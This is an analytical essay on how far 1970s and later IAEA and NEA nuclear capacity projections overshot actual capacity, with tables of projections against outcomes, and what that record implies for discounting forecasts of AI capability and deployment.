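# Failed nuclear power projections and what they imply for AI forecasts

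## What is the argument from nuclear power to AI?

In the 1970s, governments and international agencies published estimates of future nuclear power that were far too high. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* (Goodman and Krymm, 1975), an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), projected that the world would have about 3,600 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity in 2000. The actual capacity that year was 351 GW from 438 plants (IAEA, 2001), a little under a tenth of the projection. Experts now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to improve and spread very fast, and someone who knows the nuclear record might reasonably wonder whether to believe them.

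Both figures are for installed capacity, the most power that a set of plants can deliver at once. One large reactor has a capacity of about 1 GW. A reactor that stands idle for half the year delivers half the electricity, but its capacity is unchanged. Totals also vary slightly with counting rules. The 351 GW is net capacity. Gross capacity, which includes the power that a plant itself uses, is about 5% higher, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. For 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident in Japan, the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Capacity Trend* gives 376 GW for reactors that ran at some point in the year and 351 GW for those still in operation at its end. These differences are far too small to explain a gap of more than 3,200 GW.

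### The premises

Put as an argument, the worry about AI runs as follows.

1. Expert bodies overestimated the growth of nuclear power, a promising technology, for decades.
2. They did so for general reasons, which would mislead forecasters about many other technologies too.
3. Forecasts of AI share those reasons.
4. So people should discount optimistic forecasts of AI: they should expect less than the forecasters do, or expect it later.

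Nobody seems to have published the argument in this full form. The premises are reconstructed from points that several writers make separately. "Optimistic" here describes any forecast of fast or large growth, whether or not the growth would be good for anyone.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which in turn depends on why nuclear power fell short. Goodman and Krymm reasoned that, on cost alone, utilities in large grids would build almost nothing but nuclear plants for steady supply from 1980 on, but they identified two kinds of constraint. Some affect any new technology that needs a lot of capital and advanced engineering. The main one was financing, because inflation and interest rates were then at their peaks. Others came from the risks of running reactors and controlling their fuel, problems they considered "without parallel in other technologies". The lesson carries over to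 other capital-intensive technologies, perhaps including AI, if money and engineering explain the shortfall, but much less well if the explanation is reactor safety and public fear about it.

### Who made the projections, and why

The IAEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that reports to the United Nations, both promotes atomic energy and oversees its use. Under its Statute, it must try to "accelerate and enlarge" what atomic energy does for peace, public health and living standards. It must also set safety standards and run safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material meant for peaceful use does not go into weapons.

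The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA)*, the NEA's 33 member countries have about 85% of the world's nuclear capacity. Under Article 1 of its statute (1995), the agency's purpose is to further the production and uses of nuclear energy. Article 4 adds economic studies to its tasks, and Article 10 requires its governing committee to report every year on the industry's "situation and prospects". In its mission statement, the agency promises "authoritative assessments" to governments deciding on nuclear policy.

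Bodies with such mandates also publish the outlook for the industry, partly because somebody has to estimate early how much fuel reactors will need. Most reactors need enriched uranium, in which a plant has raised the share of the kind that splits easily, and enrichment plants take years to build. Goodman and Krymm were making this kind of estimate, and much of their article converts gigawatts into tonnes of uranium and units of enrichment work. A later article in the IAEA Bulletin made the same kind of calculation from newer capacity forecasts.

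That purpose can bias the projections upward even when everyone is honest, because a planner who fears a shortage more than a surplus will prefer the higher estimate. Goodman and Krymm thought the danger of too little enrichment capacity was serious enough to suggest international cooperation to prevent it, though they also noted that the fuel business had suffered mostly from over-capacity.

The inputs also skewed the numbers. For countries with centrally planned economies, the two authors used national planning objectives as inputs to the forecast wherever they could get them. According to the IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power Estimates for the Period up to 2050* (2025), the agency still uses projections supplied by countries, along with its own reactor data and the judgement of outside experts. A government that wants reactors has little reason to submit a low projection.

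Forecasters may also have had a motive to aim high. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences observes that many energy forecasts exist to further political or social agendas, such as when people use projections of rapid demand growth to push for new power plants. It is hard to show whether that happened at the IAEA in 1975. An agency with a mandate to promote a technology can still make honest mistakes, and forecasters in those years also overestimated other energy sources. The Academy compared several models from the early 1970s with actual US energy use in 2000, and almost all of them were much too high for energy of every kind. Institutional bias is at most part of what premise 2 needs.

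### Projections, forecasts, scenarios and targets

Whether an agency was wrong depends on what it claimed. A forecast states what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability. A projection is a figure for the future that follows from stated assumptions, and its author may or may not think it is the most likely outcome. A scenario is a set of such assumptions and the resulting figures. The World Nuclear Association distinguishes exploratory scenarios, which start from present policies and work forward, from normative ones, which start from a desired result and work back to what it would take.

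A target is something that somebody wants or has promised. At the COP28 climate conference in December 2023, a group of countries pledged to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. The IAEA counts 31 signatories. If capacity only doubles, those countries will have missed their target, but that wouldn't mean any forecaster had made a mistake.

Each year the IAEA publishes a low and a high projection for nuclear power. The low case assumes that present trends continue and laws change little, while the high case takes national ambitions for nuclear power into account. Both assume the same growth in the economy and in electricity demand. The IAEA warns that the estimates are "not intended to be predictive" and do not cover every feasible outcome.

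News reports make the IAEA's projections sound firmer than they are. Hunt (2026), in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*, reports that in the latest edition capacity grows from 377 GW at the end of 2025 to 696 GW by 2060 in the low case, an increase of about 85%, and to 1,284 GW in the high case. Capacity triples only in the high case, yet Hunt writes that it is "now forecast to more than triple". In October, an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (2026), reported that the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, expected that nuclear use "could more than triple". If the world has 700 GW in 2060, the low case will have been almost exactly right, but many people will remember the forecast as a failure.

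However, the disclaimer can also shield forecasts from fair criticism. If a body publishes two figures, denies that either is a prediction and allows that the truth may lie outside both, no outcome can prove it wrong, yet governments and companies still plan with its numbers. A fair test of such a range is whether outcomes repeatedly fall outside it on the same side.

It is fair to count the 3,600 GW figure as a failed forecast. Goodman and Krymm labelled it "most likely" in one table and made it their reference case in another, with a separate and admittedly hypothetical maximum of 5,300 GW. They also thought there was a good case for expecting nuclear plants to supply more than half of the world's electricity by the turn of the century. According to the IAEA, the share in 2000 was about 16%. Goodman and Krymm wrote at length about uncertainty, and pointed out that forecasts of US capacity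 for 1980 had almost quadrupled between 1962 and 1970 and then dropped by 30% in four years, but they still gave a central estimate. Krymm later became more cautious. In an article published in 1980, after his death, he and Charpentier declined to give detailed quantitative forecasts of energy demand because, they said, these always contain a good deal of "uncertainty and arbitrariness".

### Capability and deployment

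There are at least two kinds of AI forecast, and the nuclear record bears on them differently. Premise 3 does not distinguish between them.

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. In 1958 two founders of the field, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A machine first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

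A deployment forecast concerns how widely people will use AI by a given date, or with what economic effect. In an extract on Big Think, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil mocks the idea that AI should have taken over all medical diagnoses by now because computers had already beaten the best players of chess and Go. This reasoning goes from capability to deployment and omits most of the steps in between. A good program is enough to win at Go, but before AI can take over diagnosis, hospitals also have to buy the system and reorganise around it, regulators have to approve it, and somebody has to accept liability for its errors.

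Goodman and Krymm's 3,600 GW figure was a deployment forecast. About 200 power reactors were running in 1975, and the technology was known to work. Goodman and Krymm were wrong about how many more reactors the world would order and finish. Their error is therefore most directly relevant to forecasts of how far AI will spread. Applying it to forecasts of what AI will be able to do requires a further reason to think that research faces the same problems as construction.

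### The outside view

One version of the argument doesn't require settling what caused the nuclear shortfall. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways to make a forecast. A forecaster taking the inside view predicts the outcome from the details of the case at hand, such as its plan and likely obstacles. A forecaster taking the outside view sets those details aside and looks at how a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to be informative, turned out.

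Their best-known example is a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After they had guessed, one of them, an expert on curricula, tried to recall how similar teams had fared. He thought about 40% had given up and none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. He had already known this when he made his own guess, which was similar to everyone else's.

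Someone taking the outside view on AI would worry less about why nuclear forecasts failed and simply note that they did. The difficulty is choosing a reference class, because AI could belong with energy technologies, very large construction programmes, software, or inventions like electricity that spread through the whole economy, and these have different records. Nuclear power is also a single case, and people pick it because it disappointed. Solar panels are an energy technology too, and energy agencies underestimated their growth for years. A forecaster who took solar as the model would correct AI forecasts upward. Forecasters can therefore use the outside view to skip premise 2 only by collecting many more cases, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Turning those cases into a numerical correction is a further problem.

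### Who has compared the two

Smil comes closest to the argument in *Invention and Innovation* (2023), a history of hype and failure. According to a *Nature* review quoted on Penguin Random House's page for the book, he sorts failed inventions into those that were welcome at first but later unwelcome, such as leaded petrol, those that never arrived, such as controlled nuclear fusion, and those that were over-hyped, such as nuclear fission and supersonic flight. Smil gives AI a couple of pages and suggests measuring its progress over decades and generations.

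Smil's book therefore covers both sides of the comparison, but it collects disappointments without working out how much the error in one forecast should change belief in another. His examples also mix capability with deployment. "In 2022 there were no fully self-driving cars," he writes on Big Think, but by then Waymo had been selling driverless rides in part of the Phoenix area for about two years. His claim is true only if "fully self-driving" means able to drive anywhere.

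Academic writers often compare AI with nuclear technology for other purposes. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them into four areas, none of which is forecasting: the early development and control of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Writers in this literature use the IAEA as a model for a body that might one day oversee AI, and they rarely mention its record as a forecaster. This is weak evidence that nobody has made the argument, because Hatz searched for work on AI risk and governance and would have passed over an essay on forecasting.

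Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies play a large part in building it. Hatz replies that the analogy is still largely useful despite such differences. Nuclear history can supply concepts, or show which policies would not work for AI, even if the two technologies are not much alike. The forecasting argument, however, depends on the sources of error being the same, so every relevant difference weakens it.

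Critics of short timelines, who doubt that human-level AI will arrive within a few years, make a related argument, that many technologies improve quickly at first and then slow down. They cite the cost of sequencing genomes more often than nuclear reactors as an example.

Others draw the opposite lesson from nuclear history. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both cite the physicists who doubted, shortly before it happened, that anyone would release energy from the atom. *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to them on the forum LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the first reactor probably still seemed fifty years away to people outside the project when it was already running in a squash court in Chicago. He thinks human-level AI could arrive with as little public warning. The post disputes how much a few such cases prove. A commenter responds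 that the exact odds the physicist Enrico Fermi gave are a distraction from the important question of how uncertain everyone should have been.

The two lessons are compatible because they concern different kinds of forecast. The doubting physicists were too pessimistic about capability, namely whether a chain reaction would work at all, while the agencies of the 1970s were too optimistic about deployment. Someone who applied both lessons to AI would lower forecasts of how fast it will spread and be less confident in forecasts of what it can do, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

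## How far did the nuclear projections of the 1970s miss?

In 1955 the world had two power reactors with a combined capacity of about 7 megawatts. Goodman and Krymm estimated that by the end of 1975 it would have more than 200, with a combined capacity of 92 GW, more than four times the capacity five years earlier. In their reference case, growth slowed to less than threefold over the next five years, bringing capacity to 255 GW in 1980, then 663 GW in 1985, 1,355 GW in 1990 and 3,600 GW in 2000. Even with this slowdown, their figure for 1980 was already nearly twice the actual capacity.

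### How Goodman and Krymm made their estimates

The two authors sorted countries into three groups and used a different method for each.

- **OECD countries** (2,600 GW in 2000). They relied on analyses by groups of national experts, taken from a joint NEA and IAEA report of August 1973 and an OECD study that updated it in November 1974.
- **Developing countries** (360 GW). They used an IAEA market survey. Its staff had visited eleven countries and then applied the same method to others.
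- **Centrally planned economies** (640 GW). Besides national planning objectives, they used the past relationship between the Soviet nuclear programme and the American one to project Soviet capacity, so a mistake about the United States could carry over to the Soviet figure. They left out mainland China for lack of information.

Goodman and Krymm called adding these numbers up "a somewhat questionable procedure". The inputs differed in scope and reliability, and a simple sum ignored how national plans might affect each other. The second problem is probably more serious. Some of the errors in independent estimates cancel out when they are added, but countries that all plan to build at once will compete for the same manufacturers, lenders and fuel suppliers, so their plans are likely to fail together.

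The maximum case of 5,300 GW was a stress test for the fuel supply. It assumed that large electricity systems everywhere would choose power plants on cost alone and that every constraint specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years.

The 3,600 GW figure was not unusual for its time. Goodman and Krymm printed it next to a range from *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000* (1974), by the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Commission expected the world to have between 2,450 and 3,950 GW in 2000. Actual capacity was 2,100 GW below the low end of that range, a miss larger than the range's 1,500 GW width.

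### The projections and the outcomes

The table below also includes two later sets of projections. One is from the IAEA's *Nuclear Power in Developing Countries*, a report on a May 1977 conference, and the other is from Krymm and Charpentier's 1980 article, *Nuclear Power Development*. The actual capacities come from the IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007), which gives 350 GW for 2000, though the agency had earlier reported 351. All figures are in GW, and the numbers in brackets are actual capacity divided by projected capacity.

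| | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual capacity | 134 | 247 | 319 | 350 |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | 198–269 (0.50–0.68) | 521–695 (0.36–0.47) | 1,050–1,475 (0.22–0.30) | 2,450–3,950 (0.09–0.14) |
| Goodman and Krymm, 1975, reference | 255 (0.53) | 663 (0.37) | 1,355 (0.24) | 3,600 (0.10) |
| Goodman and Krymm, 1975, maximum | 287 (0.47) | 850 (0.29) | 1,844 (0.17) | 5,300 (0.07) |
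| IAEA, 1977 | 162–207 (0.65–0.83) | 305–460 (0.54–0.81) | 558–909 (0.35–0.57) | 1,403–2,227 (0.16–0.25) |
| Krymm and Charpentier, 1980 | – | 289–353 (0.70–0.85) | – | 1,030–1,650 (0.21–0.34) |

Every projection in the table was too high, including the low end of every range. Longer-range projections missed by larger ratios.

The miss for 1980 is in some ways the most surprising, because a plant due to run by 1980 would normally have been on order by 1975. Goodman and Krymm expected about 400 plants in 26 countries. According to the IAEA, the world had 245 reactors in operation in 1980 and another 230 under construction, so many of the missing plants were late. By 1985 capacity had reached 247 GW, almost what Goodman and Krymm had projected for 1980.

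Delay cannot explain why the forecasters' projections for later years were so far off. At the end of 2025 the world had 377 GW of nuclear capacity, a little over half of what they had projected for 1985. Their five-year projections missed mostly because plants were finished late, but their longer-range projections overestimated how many plants would be finished at all.

Some forecasts were wrong over even shorter periods. In an article for a May 1975 symposium, Goodman and Krymm gave a figure of 82 GW for the end of that year, excluding the centrally planned economies. A year later, Krymm and Woite's *Estimates of Future Demand for Uranium and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Services* put the figure at 69 GW. It also listed a joint NEA and IAEA estimate, made in 1969, of 25.6 GW for 1970. By 1973, the two agencies had lowered their figure for 1970 to 14 GW.

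### Two errors multiplied together

Goodman and Krymm expected their 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity to be close to 40% of the world's electric capacity in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. According to the IAEA, the actual total that year was 3,165 GW, so they projected more nuclear capacity than the world had from all sources.

The nuclear share was also much lower than projected, at 11%. The projections overestimated total generating capacity by a factor of nearly three and the nuclear share by a factor of about three and a half, so they overestimated nuclear capacity by a factor of roughly ten. With the correct share, they would still have put nuclear capacity at about 1,000 GW, nearly three times too high. A large part of the error therefore came from overestimating total capacity rather than from misjudging how well nuclear power would compete with other sources of electricity.

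The three projection methods can be compared only roughly, because the IAEA's later regions do not quite match the groups used in 1975. In 1990, Western Europe had about 34% of the capacity the reference case had projected for it, North America 21%, and Eastern Europe, including the Soviet Union, 17%. The planning targets used for Eastern Europe were the least accurate, but the national experts' figures for North America were not much better.

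### Forecasts of American capacity in 1980

Goodman and Krymm warned that forecasts were unstable, citing the following estimates of US nuclear capacity in 1980. They concluded that the estimates depended on "the optimism of the forecaster" and on when they were made.

| Year of forecast | US capacity expected in 1980 (GW) |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 |
| 1964 | 75 |
| 1966 | 95 |
| 1967 | 145 |
| 1970 | 150 |
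| 1971 | 151 |
| 1972 | 132 |
| 1974 | 102 |

The United States actually had about 51 GW of nuclear capacity. I get this by taking the IAEA's figure of 56 GW for the United States and Canada together and subtracting Canada's capacity, which was a little under 5 GW at the start of 1979 according to Krymm and Charpentier.

The oldest forecast, from 1962, was the closest and the only one that was too low. It was off by 11 GW eighteen years ahead, while the 1974 forecast was twice the actual figure only six years ahead. More information about the industry did not make the forecasts better, at least until the early 1970s. This doesn't necessarily mean that the 1962 forecasters had a better method, since one of eight widely scattered forecasts is quite likely to be close to the actual figure.

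The biggest jump in the forecasts, from 95 to 145 GW, came between 1966 and 1967. By Krymm and Charpentier's count, the world's utilities ordered 14 reactors in 1965, 23 in 1966 and 33 in 1967, and forecasters probably expected the rush to continue. Orders fell to 18 in 1968 and were only 19 in 1969, but the forecast made in 1970 was higher still.

Forecasts of US capacity for 2000 did even worse. The Atomic Energy Commission forecast 850 to 1,400 GW, and the country had 98 GW, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Academy compares that outcome with a forecast of 1,200 GW, which it attributes to the Energy Information Administration. That attribution is doubtful, because Congress created the agency only in 1977, and by 1976 Krymm and Woite were already forecasting no more than 750 GW for all of North America. The 1,200 GW figure fits much better with the Commission's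 forecasts from a few years earlier.

### Six years of downward revisions

The NEA made most of its projections in this record jointly with the IAEA. Krymm and Woite listed the two agencies' successive estimates, which relied on information from member governments and excluded the centrally planned economies. The agencies' estimate for 1980 was 300 GW in 1970, 264 GW in 1973, 179–192 GW in 1975 and 178 GW in 1976. The outcome was about 120 GW worldwide, excluding Eastern Europe. Their estimates for 1985, made in the same four years, were 610, 567, 475–525 and 350–400 GW. The outcome was about 215 GW.

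Each new estimate was lower than the one before, and the last figure in each series was still far too high. If each estimate had made full use of what was known at the time, new evidence would have raised the next one about as often as it lowered it. Someone who had noticed the downward revisions in 1976 could have improved on the official numbers by assuming that they would continue.

Krymm and Woite knew the history and called it a "sobering reminder" to rely on ranges. They thought their estimates might strike readers as "highly conservative" and might even prove too conservative for the 1990s. For 2000 they projected 1,500 to 1,800 GW outside the planned economies, down from the 2,000 to 2,500 GW projected a year earlier. The outcome was about 305 GW, so even the low end of their range was nearly five times the actual figure.

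The national plans behind such totals were often even less realistic. At the conference in May 1977, according to the IAEA, Brazil planned to have 75 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, more than half of the highest IAEA forecast for Latin America. The whole region had 4 GW in 2000, and Brazil had 1.8 GW in July 2007. By that month, India had 3.8 GW against a target of 20 GW, Hungary had 1.8 GW against an expected 12 to 14 GW, and Pakistan had 0.4 GW against about 16 GW in a planning study. Egypt's 1977 plans added up to 6.6 GW and the Philippines had by then cut its own to 3.9 GW, but neither country had a reactor in operation in July 2007.

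The IAEA's 1977 forecasts for developing countries were only about half the potential market it had estimated in 1974. They still put nuclear capacity in those countries at between 293 and 437 GW in 2000, roughly as much as the entire world actually had that year.

### The estimate of 1980

By the time Krymm and Charpentier's article appeared, the projected range for 2000 had fallen to 1,030 to 1,650 GW, which was still about three to five times too high.

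The article's text gives world capacity at the beginning of 1979 as 190,000 megawatts (190 GW), but this is a misprint, since the table of reactors by country has a total of 108,922 megawatts. Growth to 1,030 GW is therefore more than ninefold, rather than the little more than fivefold implied by the misprinted figure.

Krymm and Charpentier explained that forecasts must rely on existing construction plans in the short term and on "stated and constantly revised national objectives" in the longer term. The two methods performed very differently. Most of the plants relevant to their 1985 forecast were already under construction when they made it, and their range was 17% to 43% too high. Their forecast for 2000 had to rely on governments' stated objectives.

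The forecasters could also see that orders were falling. Utilities had ordered 52 reactors in 1974 but only nine in 1978. To reach even the low end of the forecasters' range for 2000, the world would have had to add an average of about 42 GW a year. In their own table, annual orders had exceeded that amount in only three years, 1972 to 1974.

A much cruder method, counting the reactors already operating or under construction, would have done better. In 1980 the world had 134 GW in operation and 230 reactors under construction. Allowing 1 GW for each of those reactors and assuming no further orders or closures gives 364 GW, within 5% of actual capacity in 2000. Some of this accuracy is luck, because companies abandoned some of the 230 reactors and built others that they started after 1980. But it suggests that the reactors under construction were a better guide to the next twenty years than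 the national objectives were.

### Where the 4,450 GW figure comes from

Critics of nuclear power often quote an even larger number, saying that the IAEA predicted in 1974 that the world would have 4,450 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. *Nuclear power no longer competitive*, an article on the environmental news site edie, rounds this to 4,500 GW. The article reports projections by the Worldwatch Institute, an American environmental research group.

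The IAEA did make an estimate in September 1974, for a World Energy Conference paper. Goodman and Krymm reprinted it in revised form, with two figures for 2000, a "most likely" 3,600 GW and a maximum of 5,300 GW. Exactly halfway between them is 4,450 GW, so somebody probably averaged the two and passed the result on as the forecast. The original conference paper may have had different numbers, including 4,450 GW, but the exact match makes averaging the simpler explanation.

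If the number is an average of Goodman and Krymm's hypothetical maximum and their central estimate, it should not be used, because they never endorsed that average and it is 24% higher than the figure they did endorse. The critics also made forecasting errors. In the same edie article, Worldwatch expected nuclear capacity to begin a sustained decline by 2002 at the latest, but it rose from 350 GW in 2000 to 368 GW in 2005.

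### The NEA's own explanation

In 2006 the NEA itself looked back at these projections in *Forty Years of Uranium Resources, Production and Demand in Perspective*, also known as the "Red Book Retrospective". The "Red Book" is a regular report on uranium that the NEA and the IAEA have worked on together since 1965, drawing on official data from governments. The retrospective covers the 20 editions up to 2004.

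In its summary of the closing chapter, the OECD finds "sobering lessons" in how world events affected the accuracy of its projections. It argues that the 1973 oil crisis drew attention to nuclear power as an alternative to fossil fuels, which led to "overly optimistic projections" of capacity and uranium demand. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 then held the industry back for decades.

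The dates do not fit this account very well, because the optimism came before the oil crisis. The joint estimates for 1980 and 1985 were higher in 1970 than at any time after the crisis, and the American forecasts for 1980 peaked in 1971. The report of August 1973, which Goodman and Krymm used for the OECD countries, came out two months before the crisis began. It already projected 1,070 GW for 1990 outside the planned economies, almost four times the outcome. Expensive oil may have kept the estimates for 2000 high for longer, since it made nuclear power look much cheaper than oil-fired plants.

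The accidents cannot explain the first cuts either. By 1976, three years before Three Mile Island, the two agencies had already lowered their estimate for 1985 by at least a third.

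## Did later nuclear projections do better?

Projections made after 1980 missed by much less, but were usually still too high. The IAEA has published a low and a high projection every year since 1981. Its 1985 projections for 2000 were 502 and 702 GW, less than half of the range that Krymm and Charpentier had published five years earlier. Actual capacity in 2000 was 350 GW, so even the low projection was 43% too high. Goodman and Krymm's projection of 3,600 GW had been more than 900% too high.

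In 2007 the IAEA calculated what it called the realization rate of its older projections, meaning actual capacity as a percentage of projected capacity. For low-case projections fifteen years ahead, the rate rose from 70% in the 1985 edition to 82% in the 1990 edition. The agency took the improvement as a sign that national plans "were becoming more realistic".

Slower growth also made forecasting easier. Capacity rose by 42% between 1985 and 2000, but by only 15% between 1990 and 2005. A 1990 forecast of no change would have been 13% too low for 2005, while the IAEA's low case was 22% too high.

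Even the five-year projections could be far off. In 1985 the IAEA projected 372 to 400 GW for 1990, but the actual figure was 319 GW. The world had 247 GW running in 1985 and another 144 reactors under construction, at about 1 GW each. Companies would have had to finish nearly all of those reactors within five years to reach even the low projection.

### The pessimism around 2000

By 2000 the industry had almost stopped growing. The world had 435 operating reactors, the same number as in 1995, and only 35 under construction. The IAEA's low case for 2020 was now 300 GW, a fall of 50 GW, and its high case was 520 GW.

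The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy in general, was gloomier. In 2000 its only scenario had 323 GW of nuclear capacity in 2020, which was 22% below the actual 415 GW (counted gross, as the IEA does). According to the World Nuclear Association, its predecessor, the Uranium Institute, did far better. The institute's reference case from 2000 was 395 GW, and net capacity in 2020 was 398 GW. An industry body has an obvious reason to publicise this comparison, and one accurate projection doesn't prove that the institute's method was good. But in this case the forecasters with a commercial interest in nuclear power were more accurate than the more neutral agency.

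US government projections from the 1990s were also too low. Late in the decade, the Energy Information Administration expected utilities to retire about half of the country's nuclear capacity by 2020 and to build no replacements. It was right that utilities would build very little, but capacity barely fell, from 98 GW in 2000 to about 97 GW in 2020, mainly because regulators let most reactors run past their original 40-year licences.

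*The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2011), a sceptical paper that compares official estimates with outcomes, says that growth scenarios from past decades "were almost never realized". This is largely true, but it leaves out the years when official bodies projected decline and capacity grew instead. So the first premise of the argument about AI, that experts overestimated nuclear power for decades, holds for most periods, but not around 2000.

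Even then, it was mostly the energy agencies that were pessimistic. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 long-range scenarios. According to the IAEA, their median nuclear capacity was 819 GW in 2030 and 1,607 GW in 2050. The world had 377 GW at the end of 2025 and will not reach 819 GW by 2030.

### The renaissance and Fukushima

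In the following decade the agencies became optimistic again, and the industry began to talk about a nuclear renaissance. The IAEA's projections for 2030, in GW, show how quickly its outlook changed.

| Edition | Low case for 2030 | High case for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 418 | 640 |
| 2006 | 414 | 679 |
| 2007 | 447 | 691 |
| 2008 | 473 | 748 |
| 2010 | 546 | 803 |
| 2013 | 435 | 722 |

The 2007 figures come from World Nuclear News' *IAEA: Nuclear capacity could double by 2030*, and the 2013 figures come from its *IAEA foresees continued growth in nuclear capacity* (2013).

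In the IAEA's *Nuclear's Great Expectations*, Hans-Holger Rogner, who headed the agency's planning section, explained the increases. Reactors had become more reliable, and the average plant produced more than 80% of its maximum possible output, up from 67% in 1990. Their safety record was excellent, gas and coal were becoming more expensive, and governments were worried about energy security and the environment. These were good reasons to keep existing reactors running, but most of them had little bearing on whether companies could build new ones on time and at an acceptable cost.

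*Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power Estimates for the Period up to 2030* (IAEA, 2008) assumed in its low case that several barriers would persist in most countries: slow growth in electricity demand in rich countries, public opposition, and trouble with financing and technology transfer. It still projected that capacity would grow by 27%. In the high case, capacity doubled, which the IAEA called a "moderate revival".

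Actual capacity had barely changed, from 368 GW in 2005 to 372 GW at the end of 2009. The optimism had some basis, since the number of reactors under construction had doubled over the same period, from 27 to 55, and 20 of the 55 were in China. But those 55 reactors totaled only 51 GW, while the IAEA's 2010 edition projected an increase of between 174 and 431 GW by 2030.

In 2008 the NEA expected nuclear capacity in 2050 to be 1.5 to 3.8 times its 2008 level, or roughly 560 to 1,400 GW. The IAEA's 2010 range was almost the same, with a low case of 590 GW and regional high cases that add up to 1,415 GW. That year the IEA and the NEA also published a joint roadmap with 1,200 GW in 2050. The roadmap was a normative scenario built around a climate goal, so scoring it as a forecast would be unfair, but the two agencies lowered the figure to 930 GW in the 2015 edition.

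After a tsunami caused the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and Germany decided to give up nuclear power. The IAEA at first lowered its projections only modestly. Two years after the accident, its range for 2030 was about where it had been in 2007, before the last and most optimistic revisions. The low case kept falling after that. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear capacity could more than double by 2050, says IAEA* reports that in the low case of the 2017 edition, capacity falls from 392 GW at the end of 2016 to 345 GW in 2030. In seven years the agency had cut its low case for 2030 by 201 GW, or more than a third.

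Nuclear capacity in 2030 will probably fall below even the low case of the 2008 range, 473 GW. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*, the world had 377 GW in operation at the end of 2024 and 62 reactors, with 64 GW, under construction. Suspended reactors, mostly Japanese, account for about another 20 GW. If every one of these reactors were running in 2030, the total would be about 461 GW. A few reactors begun since the end of 2024 could also be ready by 2030, but closures and delays will probably outweigh them.

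The 2017 low-case projection of 345 GW may turn out to be too low. Both then and around 2000, the agency seems to have projected too much decline in its low case after a bad period.

### The projections of 2026

In September 2026 the IAEA raised its projections for the sixth year in a row. Before these increases, its range for 2050 was 363 to 715 GW (Nuclear News, *IAEA: Nuclear to continue to play key role in low-carbon energy production*, 2020). The range is now 641 to 1,045 GW. The low case has risen by 77% in six years, and by 14% in the last year.

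Installed capacity has not grown since 2020, when it was 398 GW. At the end of 2025 it was 377.1 GW, or 397 GW including suspended reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) lists three reactors that started supplying power in 2025 and seven that closed permanently. Construction began on eleven more, nine in China and two in Russia.

Hunt reports that the IAEA's reasons for the latest increase include the energy crises since 2022 and new interest from lenders such as the World Bank. The agency has also mentioned the electricity needs of the digital economy. Support from development banks is new, and could ease the financing problem that the agency listed among the barriers in 2008. Energy security is an older reason. Rogner gave it in 2008, and the OECD thinks it was behind the optimism of the 1970s.

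A run of revisions in one direction is a poor guide to where the projections will go next. The cuts of the 1970s were followed by more cuts, but after the IAEA repeatedly raised its low case for 2030 between 2006 and 2010, the increases stopped within a year. Six increases in a row are therefore weak evidence that the agency is still too cautious, and equally weak evidence that it is about to lower its projections.

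The construction rates the projections require are more informative. By 2060 the low case needs 521 GW of new capacity and the high case 1,017 GW, or about 15 and 29 GW a year on average. World capacity grew by 23 GW a year between 1980 and 1985, the fastest five-year period in the IAEA's 2007 review, and by 14 GW a year over the next five years. The industry would therefore have to build at roughly its late-1980s pace for 35 years to meet the low case, and faster than in its best five years for just as long to meet the high case. China could make these rates less far-fetched than they sound, but it would have to do much of the building.

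Part of the new capacity would come from small modular reactors, units of up to 300 megawatts that companies hope to make largely in factories. Their share of new capacity in the low case rose from 5% in the 2025 edition (about 16 GW by 2050) to 23% in the 2026 edition (120 GW by 2060). The later end date explains some of this increase, but the low case is supposed to continue present trends, and there is hardly a trend to continue when only a few of these reactors exist or are under construction.

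In July 2026 the NEA published four scenarios for nuclear capacity in 2050. NEA's *Meeting the moment* puts the lowest at 347 GW, with closures in OECD countries cancelling out new plants as "recent momentum fails to translate into sustained deployment". On current trends capacity reaches 619 GW, mostly because of projects outside the OECD. Balkan Green Energy News gives 883 GW for an "ambitious" scenario and 1,324 GW for a "transformative" one. Only the transformative scenario would meet the pledge to triple capacity, and ANS's *NEA: "Transformative scenario" is needed to reach COP28 goal by 2050* reports that achieving it would take major changes in OECD countries' policies, financing and ability to carry out projects.

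The NEA's current-trends figure is very close to the IAEA's low case of 641 GW, but only the NEA includes a scenario for a failed revival. If the 2020s revival fails as the renaissance did, the outcome will be inside the NEA's range and far below the IAEA's. However, the NEA's range is of little use to planners because its top is almost four times its bottom.

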